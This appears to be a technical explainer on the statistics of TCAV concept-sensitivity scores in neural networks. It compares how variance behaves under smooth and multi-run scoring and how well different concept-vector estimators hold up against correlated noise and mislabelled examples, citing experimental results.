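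The ratio $\mu/\tau$ determines how often the sign comes out the same, and it can be large even when the direction is poor. In the earlier made-up example with 50 images per set and 1,000 activations, two CAVs were 71° apart. The noise there is spread evenly, so $\tau$ is only about 0.045 times the gradient's length times the distance $D$ between the two means. An input whose gradient lies within 85° of the true direction has a ratio of at least 2, and its sign comes out wrong in at most 2.3% of redraws. Signs become unreliable for inputs whose gradients are almost perpendicular to the concept direction. In 1,000 dimensions most arbitrary gradients are close to perpendicular, so a network that hardly uses a concept can easily have many such inputs.

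### Counting signs

Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity of a fixed input as a draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. This is reasonable for the difference of means, which averages many independent examples. The input then counts as positive with probability

$$p = \Phi(\mu/\tau),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function, the probability that a standard bell-curve draw falls below a given value. A vote that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$. This reaches its maximum of 1/4 at $p = 0.5$, and no quantity confined to the range from 0 to 1 can have a larger variance.

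With the concept set fixed, $\tau$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. The table shows three inputs as the reference set grows, with ratios $\mu/\tau$ of 0, 0.1 and 1 at $N = 100$.

| Reference images, $N$ | Vote variance, no effect | Vote variance, weak effect | Vote variance, moderate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.248 | 0.133 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.244 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.133 | below 0.001 |
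| 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |

For the input with no effect, a better CAV brings the sensitivity closer to zero, but half of the redraws still land on each side of zero. The weak effect does stabilise eventually, but an analyst who increases the reference set from 100 to 400 would see almost no change and could easily conclude that the variance had stopped falling.

### Must some variance remain?

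Wenkmann and Garreau argue that the variance of the TCAV score need not vanish as $N$ grows. Some inputs of a class may have a sensitivity at or near zero, so its sign keeps changing from one trained CAV to the next. Because every input shares the same CAV, these sign changes are correlated, and averaging over the class doesn't cancel them. If a fraction $f$ of the inputs change sign together, with either sign equally likely, the score has variance $f^2/4$ regardless of class size.

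The argument works for inputs exactly at zero. For inputs near zero, what counts as "near" depends on $\tau$, which keeps shrinking. Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Analyzing Bagging*, studied a simpler form of the same situation, deciding whether the average of a sample lies below a threshold. The decision stays unstable only if the distance between the threshold and the true average is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. If the threshold is farther away, the decision eventually comes out the same way every time.

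Quadrupling $N$ halves the width of the band in which the signs of the sensitivities are unreliable. If the class's sensitivities are spread smoothly across zero, the fraction $f$ of inputs inside the band also halves. If those inputs flip sign together, the variance of the TCAV score, $f^2/4$, falls to a quarter of its previous value, the same $1/N$ rate as for the CAV. If they flipped independently, the variance would fall more slowly, like $1/\sqrt{N}$, but it would start much smaller because averaging over the class would reduce it.

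The score's variance stays above zero as $N$ grows only if some inputs have a limiting sensitivity of exactly zero but a nonzero gradient. (An input with a zero gradient has zero sensitivity in every run, so its contribution to the score never changes.) For a single photograph that would be a coincidence, but it can happen to a whole class at once if everything after the layer is linear, because all inputs then share one gradient. If the network ignores the concept, so that this gradient is perpendicular to the limiting CAV, the score jumps between 0 and 1 from run to run, with a variance of 1/4 at any $N$. An analyst who tests an unused concept at the last pooling step of a ResNet should therefore expect a score that looks conclusive but reverses between runs about half the time.

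Even if no input's value is exactly zero, a larger reference set stabilizes the signs only for the concept images used. With another team's photographs of stripes, an input whose value is near zero may get the opposite sign.

### How large is the measured plateau?

Wenkmann and Garreau observed that the variance of the TCAV score levels off, either immediately or after a short initial fall. They fitted curves of the same form as those for the CAV, $a/N + b$. The table converts the variances to standard deviations, which are in the same units as the score.

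| Model and layer | CAV method | Fitted variance of the score | SD at $N = 10$ | SD at $N = 300$ | SD from the floor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer2 | Logistic regression | 0.0396/N + 0.00134 | 0.073 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| ResNet-50, layer2 | Difference of means | 0.0429/N + 0.000329 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| CLIP, layer 8 | Logistic regression | 0.163/N + 0.00133 | 0.133 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
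| BERT, layer 4 | Logistic regression | 0.329/N + 0.0226 | 0.236 | 0.154 | 0.150 |
| BERT, layer 4 | Difference of means | 0.449/N + 0.00000002 | 0.212 | 0.039 | 0.0001 |

The variance floor of 0.00134 in ResNet-50 is a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a typical score of 0.90 would fall between about 0.86 and 0.94 in most runs. Few conclusions depend on a difference that small. In BERT the floor is a standard deviation of 0.15, enough to turn 0.6 into 0.45. If a fraction $f$ of the inputs flips together, the variance is $f^2/4$, so these floors correspond to about 7% of the inputs in ResNet-50 and about 30% in BERT.

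The two rows for BERT's layer 4 suggest that counting signs does not always produce a plateau. The variance of the score falls 30-fold between $N = 10$ and $N = 300$ with the difference of means, in proportion to $1/N$, but only 2.3-fold with logistic regression. The logistic-regression CAV had not settled over this range, so the signs being counted kept flipping. Its own variance fell by a factor of about 5, and its fitted curve also has a floor.

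Much of the plateau in BERT therefore probably comes from how the direction is fitted. The comparison is imperfect, because the two methods converge to different directions and different inputs may lie near zero for each. Borderline inputs may also contribute to the plateau in the logistic case, where the score's variance fell less than the CAV's. But the experiments don't show that some variance would remain however large the sample, and the theory gives no reason to expect this outside the special cases above.

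### A smooth vote instead of a sign

Kim and colleagues noted in their original paper that one could replace the fraction of positive signs with a measure that depends on the magnitude of the sensitivities. Schnoor and colleagues developed one such measure, α-TCAV, in which each input contributes $\Phi(\alpha S(x))$ instead of 0 or 1. A strongly positive sensitivity still gives a value near 1 and a strongly negative one a value near 0, but a sensitivity near zero gives about 0.5. As $\alpha$ grows, the values approach the 0 or 1 of ordinary TCAV, and as it shrinks toward zero, they all approach 0.5.

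Choosing one $\alpha$ for a whole class doesn't work well, because the same CAV noise affects inputs differently depending on their gradients. The spread of sensitivities across a class can't serve as the yardstick either, since it mixes real differences between inputs with noise in the CAV. Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each sensitivity by its own standard deviation across redraws, $t_i = S(x_i)/\tau_i$, and average over the $m$ inputs of the class:

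$$\mathrm{TCAV}^{(\kappa)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi(\kappa\, t_i).$$

The sharpness $\kappa$ no longer has units, and multiplying the CAV by a positive constant changes nothing.

For the difference of means, an analyst can estimate $\tau_i$ without ever writing down the full covariance matrix. Take the dot product of the input's gradient with every concept activation and every reference activation. Then

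$$\tau_i^2 = \frac{\text{variance over concept images}}{n} + \frac{\text{variance over reference images}}{N}.$$

Zebra D in the earlier two-unit example has the gradient $(2, 3)$. The dot products are 8 and 18 for the striped images, with a sample variance of 50, and 13 and 11 for the first pair of reference images, with a sample variance of 2. This gives $\tau^2 = 50/2 + 2/2 = 26$ and $\tau = 5.1$. The sensitivity was 1, so $t$ is about 0.2 and the vote at $\kappa = 1$ is 0.58. These are the votes for all five zebras in the two runs:

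| Zebra | Sign, first run | Smooth vote, first run | Sign, second run | Smooth vote, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.71 |
| C | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.58 |
| D | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.46 |
| E | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Score | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Zebra D's vote changes by 0.12 instead of a full point. But every other vote changes too, so the gap between the two scores shrinks only from 0.20 to about 0.13. Both smooth scores are closer to 0.5 than the sign counts are, which seems right for CAVs computed from two images per set.

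### Choosing the sharpness

Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of $\kappa$. The first is $\kappa = 1$, which turns the vote into a probability. If we consider every value of an input's true sensitivity $\mu$ equally plausible before seeing any data, then after observing $S$ with noise $\tau$, the probability that $\mu$ is positive is $\Phi(S/\tau)$. An importance score of 0.67 is then the average probability, over the inputs, that a step towards the concept raises the class score.

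This reading assumes that all true sensitivities are equally plausible, which may be too generous. If they cluster around zero, with a spread about equal to the noise, the same calculation gives $\kappa = 0.71$, and votes at $\kappa = 1$ would be overconfident.

In bagging, an analyst draws new samples from the available data with replacement, repeats the decision on each and averages the results. Bühlmann and Yu showed that this turns a yes-or-no decision about an average into the same smooth vote, of the form $\Phi(t)$. When the true average lies exactly on the threshold, the variance falls from 1/4 to 1/12. Bagging also reduces the mean squared error, measured against the average yes-or-no vote, whenever the threshold is within about 2.3 standard errors of the true average. So an analyst could probably approximate the score at $\kappa = 1$ by resampling both image sets, computing an ordinary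 TCAV score each time and averaging. This could be useful for logistic regression, which has no simple formula for the covariance of its CAV.

The second value reproduces the average result of multi-run TCAV. Suppose that the analyst divides all the examples, concept and reference alike, into $s$ equal batches and fits one CAV to each. Each CAV has $s$ times the variance, so an input's expected vote is $\Phi(\mu/(\sqrt{s}\,\tau))$, where $\tau$ is the noise of the CAV from all the examples together. The smooth vote has the expected value $\Phi\big(\kappa\mu/(\tau\sqrt{1+\kappa^2})\big)$. The two agree for every $\mu$ if

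$$\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{\sqrt{s-1}}.$$

With five batches, $\kappa$ is 0.5. With two batches it is 1, so the two choices coincide.

Schnoor and colleagues use a weak effect with $\mu/\tau = 0.4$ and $s = 5$ as an example. The table gives the mean and variance of one input's vote under each method. It also gives the vote's mean squared error for both this effect and a clear one with $\mu/\tau = 2$. The error is measured against the true sign, which is 1 because both effects are positive.

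| Method | Mean, weak effect | Variance, weak effect | Squared error, weak effect | Squared error, clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single TCAV run | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Multi-run TCAV, $s = 5$ | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Smooth vote, $\kappa = 0.5$ | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Smooth vote, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the weak effect, a single run does worse than always reporting 0.5, and the other methods do only slightly better than 0.5. The sensitivity is less than half the size of its noise, so no vote can recover much from it. For the clear effect, multi-run TCAV has almost three times the squared error of a single run, because each batch has a fifth of the examples and gets the sign wrong more often. The smooth vote at $\kappa = 1$ does well in both cases.

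The smooth vote at $\kappa = 0.5$ has the same mean as multi-run TCAV and about a third less variance. Schnoor and colleagues proved that its variance can never be higher. Under their model, the smooth vote equals the expected multi-run score given the CAV from the full set of examples, so it removes the randomness added by the particular batches. The result also holds for the score of a whole class, even after accounting for the correlation between inputs that share a CAV. It assumes that the covariance of the CAV is known exactly, but in practice it has to be estimated.

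### One large run or several small ones?

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the reference examples among several runs and averaging the scores. They applied multi-run TCAV to 2,000 reference examples divided among $s$ runs, and repeated the whole procedure ten times for each $s$. The variance of the average fell as $s$ rose. They reason that once a single score's variance has stopped falling, a larger reference set does little to reduce it, whereas averaging $s$ independent scores divides the variance by $s$. They state this $1/s$ rule as a conjecture that depends on the single score's variance having levelled off. Doubling $s$ in Captum makes the computation take about 1.5 times as long.

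Their fitted curves show where the benefit comes from. Suppose that a single run with $N$ reference examples has variance $a/N + b$, and that the analyst divides $R$ examples among $s$ runs. Each run has $R/s$ examples, and the average has variance

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{a s}{R} + b\right) = \frac{a}{R} + \frac{b}{s}.$$

Splitting the examples among several runs reduces only the floor, not the first term. For logistic regression in BERT's layer 4, dividing 300 examples among ten runs would lower the standard deviation of the score from 0.154 to 0.058. For the difference of means at the same layer, which has almost no floor, it would stay at 0.039. Switching from logistic regression to the difference of means at this layer therefore lowers the standard deviation more than splitting does, and it requires only one run.

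Schnoor and colleagues object to splitting on other grounds. Smaller sets give noisier CAVs, which push each input's expected vote towards 0.5, so a low variance is partly a sign that the score has become less informative. In the extreme case, runs with a handful of examples each would give an average close to 0.5 every time, whatever the network does. Wenkmann and Garreau's experiment measures only variance, so it can't detect this shift towards 0.5. The shift may be smaller for a whole class than the table above suggests, because increases in some inputs' expected votes partly cancel decreases in others.

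In Schnoor and colleagues' model, each batch gets its own concept images and reference images, whereas Wenkmann and Garreau reuse the same concept set in every run, so averaging can't remove that set's error. If an input has no true effect and concept noise and reference noise are equally large, its averaged vote would still have a variance of 1/12 between teams with different concept images, even with infinitely many runs. More reference images per run would increase this variance, because each team's votes would agree more often on a sign that its concept images happened to produce.

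Schnoor and colleagues have the better argument when the number of examples is fixed and the analyst uses the difference of means. A single CAV with smooth votes gives the same expected score as splitting and varies less, and an analyst who doesn't want the pull towards 0.5 can set $\kappa = 1$. The case is less settled for logistic regression, because their proof requires the CAV from all the examples to be the average of the batch CAVs, and with logistic regression it is not simply that average. When reference images are plentiful, as they often are, the analyst can largely avoid the dilemma by running several full-sized reference sets and averaging the scores, which lowers the variance without making any single CAV noisier.

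### A test on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested these predictions on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs labelled by species and visible attributes. They trained a nonlinear classifier, with three random seeds, on fixed image representations from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For ten attributes and ten bird classes, they computed CAVs by the difference of means with budgets of 40, 160 and 400 examples. At each setting, they redrew the examples 250 times and applied all the methods to the same draws. Multi-run TCAV split each budget into five equal batches, so at the smallest budget it computed each CAV from eight examples.

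The variance of the class score fell with the budget for every method, which is further evidence against a general plateau, at least up to 400 examples. Ordinary TCAV had the highest variance throughout, and the smooth score with $\kappa = 0.5$ had the lowest, while its mean stayed close to that of multi-run TCAV, as the theory predicts. The variance of the sensitivities was roughly inversely proportional to the budget, but the variance of the class scores generally fell more slowly. Schnoor and colleagues attribute this difference to the nonlinear votes and to the CAV that all inputs share.

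Smoothing hardly changed which concepts ranked highest. The ranking at $\kappa = 0.5$ correlated almost perfectly with that of multi-run TCAV, and the ranking at $\kappa = 1$ with that of ordinary TCAV. An analyst who only wants to know which of several well-separated attributes matters most would gain little from smoothing.

To judge accuracy, Schnoor and colleagues built two reference directions from separate images to stand in for the true direction. The pooled reference is the mean of all images with the attribute minus the mean of all images without it. If an attribute such as yellow breasts is common in some species and rare in others, this direction partly captures the difference between species. The species-balanced reference compares images with and without the attribute within each species, then averages these differences, giving each contributing species equal weight.

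The accuracy measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between a vote and the reference sign. A perfect vote scores 0, and a constant vote of 0.5 scores 0.25. Against the pooled reference, $\kappa = 1$ performed best. Against the species-balanced reference, the more cautious $\kappa = 0.5$ was generally more robust. The comparison excludes inputs whose reference sensitivity was within 2.576 standard errors of zero, so it provides little evidence about the most borderline inputs, where a smooth vote should matter most.

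For some of the smooth scores, the error of the class score against the species-balanced reference rose modestly as the budget grew. More examples brought the estimated CAV closer to the pooled direction, which made the gap between that direction and the species-balanced one easier to see. The fraction of positive signs could also differ considerably between the two references for the same attribute and class. In those cases, the choice of images to compare changed the result, and neither a larger budget nor a smoother vote could correct this.

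## Which way of computing the direction copes best with noisy examples?

The same images can give different explanations depending on the method used to compute the CAV. Martin (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, measured how much the concept "grassland" matters to the class "lion" at a late layer of Inception v3, an image classifier. The TCAV score averaged 0.38 with logistic regression and 0.84 with the difference of means. By the first score, grassland tends to count against "lion", while by the second it counts strongly in favour. The scores varied much less when the reference set or the choice of training images changed, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.07 respectively.

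### What each method optimises

Most analysts who fit a classifier use a support vector machine (SVM). It finds the flat boundary with the widest gap, or margin, between the two sets. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples on the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side. In logistic regression, every example affects the boundary, but those near it or on the wrong side affect it most. Ridge regression predicts a label of +1 or −1 from the activations and minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. Lasso does the same with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-set covariance matrix, which gives less weight to noisy directions.

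All of these methods predict labels from activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difference of means is instead the vector that best predicts activations from labels in the least-squares sense.

FastCAV, from Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, subtracts the mean of all the examples from the mean of the concept examples. Write $\bar x$ for the concept mean and $\bar z$ for the reference mean. The overall mean is $(n\bar x + N\bar z)/(n+N)$, so

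$$\bar x - \frac{n\bar x + N\bar z}{n+N} = \frac{N}{n+N}\,(\bar x - \bar z).$$

FastCAV is therefore the difference of means multiplied by a positive number, so the two give the same CAV once they are scaled to length one. Everything said earlier about sampling noise in the difference of means also applies to FastCAV.

Concept activation regions, a kernel-based alternative from 2022, represent a concept as a region of activation space and don't require the examples to be separable by a flat boundary.

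The methods differ greatly in computing time. A difference of means takes one pass through the activations, while fitting an SVM exactly takes time that grows with the square of the number of examples when there are more activations than examples. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared several methods on texture concepts, using reference images from ImageNet. These are their averages over the layers of ResNet50, where agreement is the average cosine between CAVs with the same concept set but different reference sets.

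| Method | Seconds per CAV | Accuracy on new images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastCAV | 0.016 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Ridge regression | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| SVM | 2.9 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| LDA | 7.8 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Logistic regression | 8.4 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

Accuracy varied so much between concepts and layers that only LDA's accuracy stands out. In the main tests, FastCAV was on average 46 times, and at most 64 times, as fast as an SVM. The difference in speed hardly matters for one CAV, but a study may need a hundred reference sets for every concept and layer. For RegNetY, a network whose layers average 1.9 million activations, the SVM runs would have taken more than four days.

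The agreement column overstates every method's reliability because the CAVs share their concept images. If concept and reference images are equally noisy, the variance formula implies that FastCAV's agreement would fall from 0.79 to about 0.58 between analysts who each collected their own concept images.

### A good classifier with the wrong direction

Suppose a layer has two units. Stripes raise the first unit's activation by 1 on average and do not change the second's, so the concept signal is $(1, 0)$. Both units also respond to brightness, which varies between photographs. This variation adds noise with variance 1 to each unit, and the noise in the two units has a correlation of 0.8.

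A bright photograph without stripes then has a high first activation and is easy to mistake for a striped one. The second unit carries no information about stripes, but it does show how bright the photograph is, so a classifier can subtract some of it to cancel the noise in the first. The best weights are

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

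The combination $a_1 - 0.8a_2$ still rises by 1 when stripes appear, but its noise has variance $1 + 0.64 - 1.28 = 0.36$ instead of 1. If the noise follows a bell curve, accuracy goes up from 69% to 80%. But the classifier's direction, $(1, -0.8)$, is 39° away from the concept signal.

Adding images won't correct the error in LDA or unpenalized logistic regression, because both converge to $(1, -0.8)$ as the two sets grow. The difference of means converges to $(1, 0)$. With 50 images per set, sampling noise typically puts it about 11° off, but that error shrinks as more images are added.

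An error of 39° can reverse a TCAV score. Suppose that the class score is $g = a_1 + 2a_2$, with gradient $(1, 2)$. The sensitivity along the stripe direction $(1, 0)$ is 1, so adding stripes raises the class score. Along the classifier's direction $(1, -0.8)$, the sensitivity is $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$ for every image, so the TCAV score is 0 when it should be 1. This happens because a step along the classifier's direction adds stripes but also darkens the photograph, and this class score depends more on brightness than on stripes.

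Pahde and colleagues took this distinction from neuroimaging, where researchers separate the weights that detect a signal (the filter) from the signal itself (the pattern). They proved a general version of the two-unit example. Let the noise consist of an even part with variance $\sigma^2$ in each unit and a part with variance 1 along the direction $(\sin\varphi, \cos\varphi)$. For a first weight of 1, the second weight that minimises the noise is

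$$-\frac{\sin\varphi\cos\varphi}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\varphi}.$$

With $\varphi = 45°$ and $\sigma^2 = 1/8$, the formula gives −0.8. It gives zero, which means the direction is correct, only when the uneven noise is exactly parallel or perpendicular to the concept signal.

### Tests with a known direction

To check this in real networks, Pahde and colleagues used concepts they could add and remove. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-lesion dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also generated pictures of artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. For each image, they computed the true direction by subtracting the activations without the concept from those with it.

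The difference of means had a higher average cosine with the true directions than the SVM did at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, on all three datasets. The SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Tests with other classifiers and networks showed the same trade-off. The true directions are themselves differences between activations with and without the concept, which may favor the difference of means. I think they are still the right standard for TCAV, because concept sensitivity is supposed to describe what happens when the concept is added.

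The bird networks had to rely on the defining part, because every other part was random. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means gave TCAV scores of 0 or 1 for every class. Scores from classifier CAVs were closer to 0.5, even though most of these classifiers were over 90% accurate on new images. For ResNet18, all the methods did perfectly. This test measures only the distance from 0.5, so a score of 0, which would mean that a part counts against its own class, is rated as highly as a score of 1.

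The methods differed most when Pahde and colleagues used them to try to repair networks that had learned to rely on the timestamp. They trained each network further, with a penalty on its sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV, and then tested it on pictures that all carried a timestamp. The table gives the accuracies.

| Network | No repair | SVM | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
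| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In VGG16, the difference of means accounted for most of the repair. In the other three networks, it beat logistic regression by one to five points. For brightness, it beat the best classifier by at most five points, and in the vision transformer it came one point behind logistic regression. For real sticking plasters in skin photographs, the methods hardly differed. So the argument about direction is sound, but its practical importance varies a lot between networks.

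### Units and penalties

Like correlated noise, the scale of a unit's activations can change a classifier's direction. If two units have equal, independent noise and the concept raises both by 1, every method converges to $(1, 1)$. Multiplying the first unit's activations by 10 changes the concept signal to $(10, 1)$, and the difference of means changes to match. A logistic regression without a penalty makes the same predictions as before with a tenth of the old weight on the first unit, so its direction becomes $(0.1, 1)$, 79° away from the signal.

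The scale of a unit's activations can also affect the sensitivities computed from a CAV. When a unit's activations grow tenfold, its gradient falls to a tenth. The difference of means for that unit grows tenfold, so the unit's contribution to the sensitivity stays the same. With logistic regression, the unit's weight also falls to a tenth, so its contribution falls to a hundredth. Pahde and colleagues note that analysts rarely normalise activations before fitting a CAV. In their tests, rescaling brought the classifier CAVs closer to the true direction, but the difference of means was still closer.

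A penalty on large weights pulls the other way. For ridge regression, the direction is proportional to

$$(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $I$ the identity matrix. In the stripes-and-brightness example this is $(1+\lambda, -0.8)$, up to length. The angle to the concept signal is 39° without a penalty, 22° at $\lambda = 1$ and 5° at $\lambda = 9$. A very strong penalty turns ridge regression into the difference of means.

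The same holds for logistic regression with unlimited reference images. If those images follow a bell curve, the limit given earlier reduces to this formula with $\lambda/n$ in place of $\lambda$. Collecting more concept images while leaving the penalty at its default therefore moves the CAV further from the difference of means. Tuning the penalty for accuracy doesn't prevent this, because the most accurate direction in this example is the tilted one.

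### Few examples, many activations

CAVs are often trained on about a hundred images, in an activation space of a hundred thousand dimensions or more. Infinitely many flat boundaries then usually separate the concept images from the comparison images without error.

If the noise is spread evenly over many activations, the methods tend to give similar directions. The images' deviations from their means are then nearly perpendicular to each other and about equally long, so no image is much more informative than the others. An SVM, which maximizes the margin, therefore gives them all similar weights, and equal weights would give the difference of means. Schmalwasser and colleagues state more formally that FastCAV matches LDA if the activations in each set follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. It also matches the SVM if, in addition, every example is a support vector.

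Real activations only partly meet these conditions. Near the output of seven networks, 52% to 88% of the concept images and 79% to nearly 100% of the reference images were support vectors. The average cosine between the FastCAV and SVM directions was 0.81 to 0.90, depending on the network, so the directions were still 26° to 36° apart.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also varied the number of images, keeping the two sets the same size. In three networks, accuracy stayed high with more than 60 images per set, and they recommend using at least 60 concept images. This is a reasonable minimum for recognising a concept, but a stable direction may need more.

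Martin tested how much the direction depends on individual images. Leaving out any one of 34 striped images barely changed the difference of means, with a cosine to the original of about 0.999. The SVM used 20 of the 34 as support vectors. Dropping one of the other 14 changed nothing, but dropping a support vector could change both the CAV and the TCAV score. Adding a single zebra photograph to the striped set increased the number of zebra photographs the SVM classified as striped from 44 to 136 out of 150, and raised the TCAV score from 0.54 to 0.61.

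Martin then removed 30 of the 34 images at random. The CAVs from the remaining four had a cosine with the original CAV of at least about 0.75 for stripes and 0.6 for grassland, with either logistic regression or the difference of means. These figures overstate how well four images would work in practice, because the four were also part of the original set and the reference images never changed. Martin doesn't recommend using so few. The lower cosine for grassland makes sense, since grassland images lay at an average distance of 99 from their own mean, compared with 75 for striped images and 108 for random ones. The square of this distance is a rough measure of per-example noise, which was about half that of random images for stripes and about 85% for grassland.

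### Noise from the fitting procedure

The SVM in the original TCAV software adds some noise of its own, because it learns through random steps that stop before they fully converge. The same images can give a different CAV each time. Martin measured the standard deviation of the TCAV score for stripes and zebras over ten reference sets and ten choices of training images:

| CAV method | Reference images | SD, middle layer | SD, late layer |
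|---|---|---|---|
| SVM with random steps | 50 | 0.054 | 0.284 |
| Average of 100 such SVMs | 50 | 0.021 | 0.166 |
| Difference of means | 50 | 0.012 | 0.085 |
| Difference of means | 500 | 0.010 | 0.042 |

Averaging over 100 random starts removes much of the spread without adding images, so a good part of the spread came from the fitting procedure. The difference of means, which has no random steps, does even better.

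Logistic regression had a smaller spread than the difference of means in a few late-layer cases, but I wouldn't count this as a win. For dots and zebras, its standard deviation was 0.011, against 0.040 for the difference of means. Its average score there was only 0.01, and a fraction that is almost always zero can't vary much.

Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial TCAV*, tried to stabilise the classifier instead of replacing it. To push the concept and reference images apart, they altered each image slightly to raise the score of the class the network already predicted. They then averaged the CAVs from ten linear classifiers. To test this, they ranked pictures from 20 ImageNet classes by their sensitivity to a concept such as "tail" and counted how many of the cat pictures they recovered. Over 50 random seeds with VGG16, average recall rose from 52% to 81%, and its standard deviation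 fell from 20.9 to 6.4 percentage points.

Averaging alone may explain most of the gain in stability. The mean of ten independent results has a standard deviation $\sqrt{10}$ times smaller than a single result, which would reduce a standard deviation of 20.9 to 6.6. For "fins", the same calculation predicts 3.5 in VGG16 and 6.1 in ResNet18, and Soni and colleagues measured 3.4 and 6.0. The match is only suggestive, since they averaged vectors rather than recall rates, and it is worse for AlexNet. The higher recall is harder to interpret, because pushing an image of a fin towards the class "shark" may add information about sharks to the CAV, which would help it find sharks without describing fins any better.

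Martin's recommendation has lasted better. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) cites Martin's work for its choice of the difference of means, which it computes from 100 image segments on each side. It also reduces noise in the examples by cutting the concept out of its background. Averaged over three networks, the resulting CAVs had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with new segments of the same concept, compared with 0.59 for CAVs from whole images.

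### Wrong labels

For the difference of means, we can calculate the cost of label errors. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$ be the true means of concept and reference activations, with $\delta = \mu_c - \mu_r$. Suppose that a random fraction $e$ of each set belongs in the other. The expected difference of means is then

$$\big[(1-e)\mu_c + e\mu_r\big] - \big[(1-e)\mu_r + e\mu_c\big] = (1-2e)\,\delta.$$

The errors make the CAV shorter on average, but it still points the right way. They add only $e(1-e)\|\delta\|^2$ to the per-example noise, which is usually many times $\|\delta\|^2$ already, so the noise hardly changes. The angle depends on the CAV variance divided by the squared length of the signal, so the analyst needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many examples in both sets to get the same angle. With 20% errors, that is $1/0.36$, or about 2.8 times as many.

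Errors reduce the signal less when they occur only in the concept set. If a fraction $e$ of the concept images are really random images and the reference set is clean, the signal shrinks to $(1-e)\,\delta$.

| Fraction of wrong labels | Examples needed, errors in both sets | Examples needed, errors in concept set only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |
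| 30% | 6.3 times | 2.0 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 2.8 times |

Classifiers cope less well with noisy examples than the difference of means does when samples are small. A boundary that separates all the examples must put the mislabelled ones on the side their labels indicate. These are the hardest examples to fit, so they tend to get a lot of weight. Pahde and colleagues gradually added pictures without a timestamp to the set labelled as having one. The classifier CAVs quickly became less accurate, while the difference of means stayed close to the true direction.

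Martin ran a similar test by adding 10 or 50 random images to the 34 striped ones. Of four methods, the difference of means gave the most consistent TCAV scores and the CAVs closest to the original. With 50 added images, about 60% of the images in the "striped" set had no stripes, which by the formula leaves 40% of the signal. In a two-dimensional projection, the CAV mainly became shorter and kept its direction, as expected from the formula.

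All of this assumes the errors are random. Suppose instead that 20% of the images labelled striped are really dotted, and that the dot signal is as long as the stripe signal $\delta$ but perpendicular to it. The CAV then converges to $0.8\,\delta$ plus 0.2 times the dot signal, which is 14° away from $\delta$. Adding more images with the same errors won't reduce that angle, just as adding images can't correct a biased reference set.

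### When the simpler estimator loses

If the goal is to detect a concept, the classifier is the better choice. In the stripes-and-brightness example, the classifier was right 80% of the time, compared with 69% for the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier CAVs for concept bottleneck models, which first score an image on each concept and then predict the class from those scores.

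The gap can be far wider. At one layer of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, Schmalwasser and colleagues found a concept that the SVM recognised with 95% accuracy and FastCAV with 55%, which is close to chance. Two units could produce such a gap if the concept signal were a quarter of the noise's standard deviation and the noise in the two units had a correlation of 0.997. The accuracies of the two methods differed by more than 25 percentage points for only 2.8% of the CAVs, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of those.

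If concept images lie on two opposite sides of the reference images, the two means coincide and their difference gives no direction. A flat boundary generally can't separate such sets either, so a kernel method could help here.

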